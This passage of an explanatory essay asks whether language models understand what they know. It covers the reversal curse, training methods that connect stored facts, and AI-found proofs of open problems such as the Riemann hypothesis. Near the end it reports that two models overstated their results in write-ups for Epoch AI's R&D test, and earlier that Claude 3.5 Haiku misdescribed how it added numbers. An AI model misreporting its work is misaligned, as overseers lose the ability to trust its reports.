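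Models could use the fact in both directions when it was in the prompt. They could evidently handle the relation between a composer and a piece of music, but training had stored the fact in a form they could use in only one direction.

The main cause seems to be the training objective. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that a sentence of the form "A is B" trains a model to predict B from A, but not A from B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves for a simplified model that training on one order leaves the weights for the reverse link at zero. More data doesn't solve the problem because, as Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) note in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, even the whole internet mentions most facts only rarely. They got much better results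 by also training models on reversed text, with names kept intact.

Changing the training objective can help too. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which has a different objective from Llama, answered about 80% of one set of reversed questions, compared with 0% for Llama. But Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, doubt that such models connect the two directions of a fact. They trained models to fill in hidden words, which raised accuracy on reversed facts about invented celebrities to 45% for one model and 86.4% for another. Accuracy fell to zero when the answer to the reversed question was never hidden in training, because the models never had to predict it.

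Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal activity for a fact and its reverse. The two patterns of activity were far apart, and a simple probe couldn't reliably tell from the difference between two facts' activity whether one fact was the reverse of the other. The models seem to have stored the fact and its reverse separately, much as a bilingual dictionary lists the same pair of words once in each half. The probe could detect only linear links, so a more complicated one might still exist.

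### Training a model to connect its facts

In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) got models to draw consequences from facts by hiding part of the input. In one of their artificial worlds, a model moves among 1,024 numbered states by two actions, L and R, which undo each other. Suppose the training data include the fact that L leads from state 2 to state 1. The researchers withheld the fact this implies, that R leads from state 1 to state 2.

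In ordinary training, the model's input included each state along a path, such as 2, L, 1, L, 0. In the other version, the input included only the starting state and the actions, but the model still had to predict every state. On three kinds of rule, including this one, models trained the ordinary way got under 1% of the withheld facts right, while models trained the other way averaged 96%.

Detkov and Thomson explain the difference with a simplified model, in which each state s is a vector x_s and each action is a matrix M. If the middle state is hidden, the model has to apply the second action to the result of the first. This encourages it to make that result the same as its usual vector for the middle state:

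M_L x₂ = x₁

If this holds for enough paths that go out by L and return by R, then M_R M_L must leave every vector unchanged, and the withheld fact follows:

M_R x₁ = M_R M_L x₂ = x₂

Ordinary training only requires M_L x₂ to make the model output "1". This vector needn't resemble the one the model uses when it starts from 1, so nothing connects the two facts.

The method also worked on language models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned on realistic articles about family relations and similar subjects. They correctly inferred 81% of withheld facts that combined two relations, such as a parent's parent being a grandparent, compared with 0% after ordinary training. Smaller language models still failed to reverse parent and child. Parents can have several children, so going from a child to a parent and back doesn't always lead to the same person. In an artificial family tree where each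 parent had one child, a small network reversed 99% of the withheld facts. When at least three quarters of parents had a second child, it reversed at most 3%.

Long chains of consequences were also difficult. In another artificial world, accuracy was 95% for facts that followed directly from the training data, 49% for those that needed one further inference and 15% for those that needed two. Training on longer paths helped.

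### Finding a rule in scattered examples

Ordinary training can sometimes teach a model to connect facts across documents. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned language models on scattered clues to the identity of an unnamed city. A model could then say that the city was Paris and use this to answer other questions, without seeing the clues again or writing out any reasoning. Models trained only on individual coin flips could say whether the coin was biased. Models trained only on pairs of numbers, x and f(x), could define f and calculate its inverse.

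*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes later work in which models correctly reported habits that fine-tuning had given them. It also cites evidence that models learn more from sources whose other statements have proved reliable.

The success with inverse functions is compatible with the reversal curse because the tasks differ in what training rewards. Identifying the city as Paris improves the model's predictions for all the clues, whereas learning to name the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* from its title improves no prediction in the training data. Pretraining has also already taught the model a good deal about Paris and common functions, so it may only have to work out which city or function fits the examples. Once it has identified a function as "add 5", it can subtract 5 without having learned each pair of numbers in reverse.

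### Broad categories and fine distinctions

A model may also connect items differently from people. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compares how language models and people group items into concepts. A person who hears about a large brown Labrador barking near a playground may remember only a big scary dog near some children, which loses detail but keeps what matters for deciding what to do.

The researchers measured how compactly each system's groups were organised and how much meaning they preserved. The models' groups broadly matched human categories, but were worse at capturing finer distinctions, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The models' groups were also more compact and kept less detail than people's. This is a reason not to treat more compression as more understanding. But the researchers measured distances between the models' internal representations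 of words, and they acknowledge that this doesn't capture every aspect of abstraction or reasoning. A model whose representations don't rank penguins as unusual birds may still be able to explain why penguins are unusual.

### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

GPT-3 had to memorise who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, because nobody could work that out. It could answer questions phrased differently from the training sentences, so its memory wasn't tied to exact wording. Nwadike and colleagues reserve "memorisation" for nearly exact recall, and use "comprehension" for word associations that still hold after rewording. But an association that holds after rewording and fails when reversed looks more like lossy memorisation than understanding.

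The reversal curse is evidence about how a model stores particular facts, which isn't enough to conclude that the model doesn't understand what a composer is. A model can store facts badly and still reason well about facts in its prompt. Similarly, most people can instantly say which letter comes after Q but take longer to say which comes before it, even though they understand alphabetical order.

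The rhyme example looks more like a failure to use knowledge, since GPT-4o could define a rhyme scheme and recognise that its own words didn't rhyme. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) similarly describes models that could explain how to compare decimals but couldn't reliably compare 9.9 with 9.11, and attributes this to separate pathways for explaining a procedure and carrying it out. Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistaken claim to have carried the 1 fits this explanation, although the method it actually used to add also worked.

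There is less evidence that such failures reflect a different form of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that a system with understanding makes patterned errors that reflect the limits of its internal model, whereas one without it fails erratically. By this standard, GPT-4o's frequent self-contradictions are evidence against its having a coherent but unfamiliar concept of rhyme or equilibrium. A model as consistent as o3-mini is a better candidate for having such a concept, but someone would still have to identify the concept and use it to predict new mistakes.

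Breaking a task into parts can help show whether a model lacks knowledge or fails to use it. For instance, before GPT-4o writes the third line of its poem, a tester could ask it to list words that rhyme with the end of the first line. If it can list them and then uses one, it probably had the knowledge but failed to apply it unprompted. If it can't list them, its correct definition was never connected to the sounds of words.

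## AI proofs of open mathematical problems

In the tests described so far, somebody already knew the answers, so copies might have reached the training data. A model that solves an open mathematical problem can't have memorised the solution, because nobody had found one.

The problem does have to be open, though. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved several unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers. A website listed the problems as open only because the mathematician who ran it hadn't come across those papers. Weil later deleted the post, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* describes the backlash to such claims.

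AI systems have since solved problems that really were open. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), a general-purpose OpenAI model resolved the unit distance problem, an 80-year-old question about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* then presented results in fields from group theory to cryptography. Finding all ten took about $2,000 of computing at the company's public prices.

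### Results from October and November 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They solve or make progress on 372 of the about 4,000 problems that the company gave the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

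About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A small program called the kernel accepts a Lean proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of those three had Lean code.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that readers still have to check which theorem the code proves. It gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The Lean statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of that statement, but it would accept a valid proof of a different theorem from the one in the paper. About 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code have code that doesn't state the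 paper's main theorem. In one case, the paper proves a conjecture from 1960, but the code covers only a corollary.

On 24 November OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, along with a Lean proof. The conjecture concerns shapes with flat faces, in any number of dimensions. A cube has six faces, and someone can walk from any corner to any other along at most three edges. According to the conjecture, the number of edges needed never grows faster than some fixed polynomial in the number of faces and dimensions, such as the square of their product. This matters for the simplex method, a standard way of finding the best solution to a planning problem, because textbook versions of it move from corner to corner. In the same release, OpenAI proved another famous conjecture about families of sets known as sunflowers. Kalai (2026) notes in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is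 False and Other Big News* that he had led open online projects on both problems.

The best-known result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers thin out. A standard formula estimates that there are 78,628 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498. The hypothesis sets a strict limit on the formula's error however far one counts, and at a million that limit is about 550.

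Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he had used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a broader version of it. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper, probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written. By the next day, the proof had passed all four machine checks described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), including one by a second, independently written checker.

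### Ruling out a stored answer

Famous problems are better evidence against retrieval than obscure ones, because many experts would have noticed an earlier solution. For the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, the model couldn't have copied a majority opinion either. According to Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, researchers disagreed about whether the conjecture was true, and most wouldn't have bet either way. A guess about whether it was true would have had an even chance of being right, but nobody can guess a complete proof, because there are too many possibilities, which is also why nobody can fill Block's lookup table.

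The model also could not have found the disproof by going through stored examples. According to a figure Huiberts got from an AI system, the smallest shape in the construction has 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions, a number with ten billion billion zeros. No computer could list the corners of such a shape, so the disproof has to be a general argument.

The proofs rule out a memorised solution, but the training data probably still contained a lot that helped. Kalai's project on the conjecture took place on a public blog in 2010, so the model may have learned from the participants' partial results and failed attempts.

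Research calculations in physics offer similar evidence. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished problems with definite answers, a typical one of which would take a world expert up to a day. The model got 49 right, for less than $3 each on average. The graders first marked several of these answers wrong, but the model had found errors in the human solutions. If it had seen those solutions in training, it would probably have repeated the errors.

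However, the physics score is based only on final answers, and a well-defined calculation mainly requires choosing known methods and applying them correctly. The score is better evidence of a robust ability than of new ideas.

### Old and new ideas in the Riemann proof

Alpöge has described the proof's main idea, which derives from a method Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov was working on a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis that concerns how many solutions an equation has in clock arithmetic.

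The method builds a polynomial that is zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, so the equation has at most D solutions. That limit is usually too weak, so Stepanov made each zero count several times. For example, (x − 1)³ has degree 3 but only one zero, at x = 1, which counts three times. If every solution is a zero that counts at least m times:

number of solutions ≤ D / m

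With D = 1,200 and m = 100, there are at most 12 solutions.

Differentiating a function shows how many times each of its zeros counts. For example, (x − 1)³ and its first two derivatives are all zero at x = 1. But there's no obvious way to differentiate a whole number, which made the method hard to use on the primes.

Alpöge and Claude found that theta lifts could substitute for repeated zeros. Theta lifting is a decades-old technique that turns one highly symmetric function into another, and each lift plays roughly the part of one repetition. Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, where X is how far one counts the primes, so counting the primes up to a million would take a chain of 1,000 lifts. Alpöge picked this suggestion as the one most likely to astonish other mathematicians.

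| Ingredient | Known or new |
|---|---|
| Making each zero count several times | Known, from Stepanov |
| Theta lifts | Known |
| Ideas from Fourier analysis, worked out in a simpler setting | New |
| A chain of √X theta lifts in place of repeated zeros | New, with the length suggested by Claude |

The proof also uses many published results, and Rubinstein has begun a census of them.

Alpöge says he chose the approach and steered the work towards the right setting, and that Claude then outpaced him. So the proof is evidence about a mathematician and a model working together. OpenAI's results from single prompts are better evidence of what a model can do alone.

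Before these results, the mathematician Terence Tao expected people to keep the creative parts of mathematics and AI to do most of the technical work (June 2026 article, quoted in Willison, 2026). Claude did a huge amount of technical work on the Riemann hypothesis, but the chain of √X lifts seems creative too.

### Recombining known techniques

Even if no stored proof existed, someone could object that the models may only recombine techniques they remember from lossy memories of thousands of papers. On this view, the Riemann proof joins Stepanov's method to theta lifts much as GPT-4 joined a metaphor to a self-serving bias in a text about duelling.

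A proof from September 2026 makes the objection more plausible. It concerns a version of the secretary problem, in which candidates arrive in random order and an employer must immediately accept or reject each one. The best strategy gets the top candidate about 37% of the time. Mathematicians had conjectured that the same guarantee holds when the employer picks several candidates under certain restrictions. *The Strong Secretary Conjecture is True for Linear Matroids* (Verdugo, 2026) proves this for one large class of restrictions. The proof came from a conversation with ChatGPT-6 Astra on 15 September. Another team posted the same result on 16 September, using what Verdugo calls "an essentially identical approach".

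The model can't have copied a paper that came out a day later. But the match between the proofs suggests that the necessary ideas were already available and that there was one natural way to combine them for this problem. If the other team also had help from AI, the match may show only that similar models find similar proofs.

The usual reply is that human proofs recombine known techniques too. A reader of the blog Computational Complexity (2026) imagined a proof resolving P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The imagined proof just mixes familiar ideas in the right way, with nothing very surprising in it. The reader thought people might still call it clever. In a sense all proofs are recombinations, since Rubinstein found that even the 17 million lines on the Riemann hypothesis rest on Lean's three standard axioms.

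The reply is right that recombining doesn't count against understanding, but it doesn't show that models choose what to combine the way people do, and choosing is the hard part. If a proof takes 20 steps, and each could use any of 1,000 known techniques, there are 10⁶⁰ possible sequences. A computer that had tried a billion a second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10²⁷. Yet most of OpenAI's October results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing on average, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The model must have had some way to identify which combinations were worth trying.

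The mathematician Daniel Litt has compared mathematics in the age of AI to the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of every possible book. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026) that Alpöge found a book containing a proof and took it off the shelf. Calegari later agreed with a critic that this wording leaves out Alpöge's agency. It also leaves out the difficulty, because the library holds every mistaken proof too, and finding the right book is as hard as writing one.

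An AI system could make its choices using a connected model of the subject, or using many local rules about which technique suits which kind of problem, like the turn-by-turn rules of the taxi network. Mathematicians also rely on rules of thumb, so using local rules wouldn't completely set AI systems apart from them. A finished proof doesn't show which the system used, and outsiders can't examine the internal activity of an unreleased system.

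### A training method that two models failed to invent

AI models did much worse in an experiment from the same month as OpenAI's big release. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

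Two newer models already had the human method in memory. They did better but still didn't fully solve the task, which is some evidence against the view that contamination explains success.

The contrast with mathematics is smaller than it looks. OpenAI's model got publishable results on about 9% of its 4,000 problems, so it would probably also have failed on a problem picked at random from that list. Epoch AI's test was a single task, and the two models that hadn't seen the method did not produce the October and November proofs. It's reasonable to conclude that current models can sometimes find new ideas, but not that they can do so on demand.

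Lean proofs and training experiments also give different feedback. Lean checks at once whether a step in a proof is valid, so a model can discard invalid steps. A training experiment costs money and gives a noisy result, which a model can misread or exaggerate. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to carry over to anything one can definitely test. Epoch AI's task was testable, though expensive to test, so its results suggest that the methods hadn't fully carried over with those models.

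### Proving a theorem and explaining it

Lean can confirm a proof that nobody understands. Huiberts believes the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture without having looked at the argument, because it has a Lean certificate. Alpöge released the Riemann proof before he had mastered all the mathematics in it. The number theorist Brian Conrad told the *New York Times* that this was "frankly completely outrageous".

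Calegari disagrees. He thinks Conrad's view belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it, and says of proof and understanding that "now they are clearly two quite different things". He tells students that understanding is the goal of mathematics, and ends his post by saying that work on the Riemann hypothesis can now begin. One of his readers pointed out that nobody understands the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups either, although mathematicians accept it. But different people did understand different parts of that proof.

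Explaining the Riemann proof has been slower than checking it by machine, which took about a day. Rubinstein used Claude and two other AI systems to write a guide in ordinary mathematical language, which reached 265 pages on 22 November. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen simpler statements, none of which it proves outright, and identifies the results it takes from the Lean code.

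Claude's own attempt was less helpful. When Alpöge had it write the proof out as a text, the result ran to more than 250,000 pages. The first theorem began with the statement that a number other than 1/2 must be either greater or less than 1/2. The text didn't separate the steps a reader could supply from the ones central to the argument, as a good expositor would.

That doesn't show that Claude lacked any grasp of the proof, since many mathematicians are better at finding arguments than at teaching them. GPT-4o had the opposite problem with rhyme schemes, which it could define but not follow. Even a clear explanation wouldn't prove that the model found the theorem that way. Claude 3.5 Haiku clearly described carrying the 1 when it had added the numbers differently.

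Understanding can also mean knowing why one is working on a problem at all. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, used the word in this sense when he told the Washington Post (2026) that understanding was the models' current weakness. He tries to solve a problem as part of a wider programme, and says the models have no such agenda. A model without an agenda could still know exactly why each step of its proof is needed.

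Wilkenfeld's logic teacher could rebuild a proof without having memorised it. A similar exercise could test whether a model knows why each step is needed. A tester could give Claude a one-page outline of the Riemann proof, without access to the original code, and ask it to reconstruct the rest. The tester could then change an assumption and ask which step fails first. Seventeen million lines of code are too many to rebuild this way, but Alpöge expects the argument to become much simpler, and Rubinstein lists a shortened version dated 25 November, five days after the announcement.
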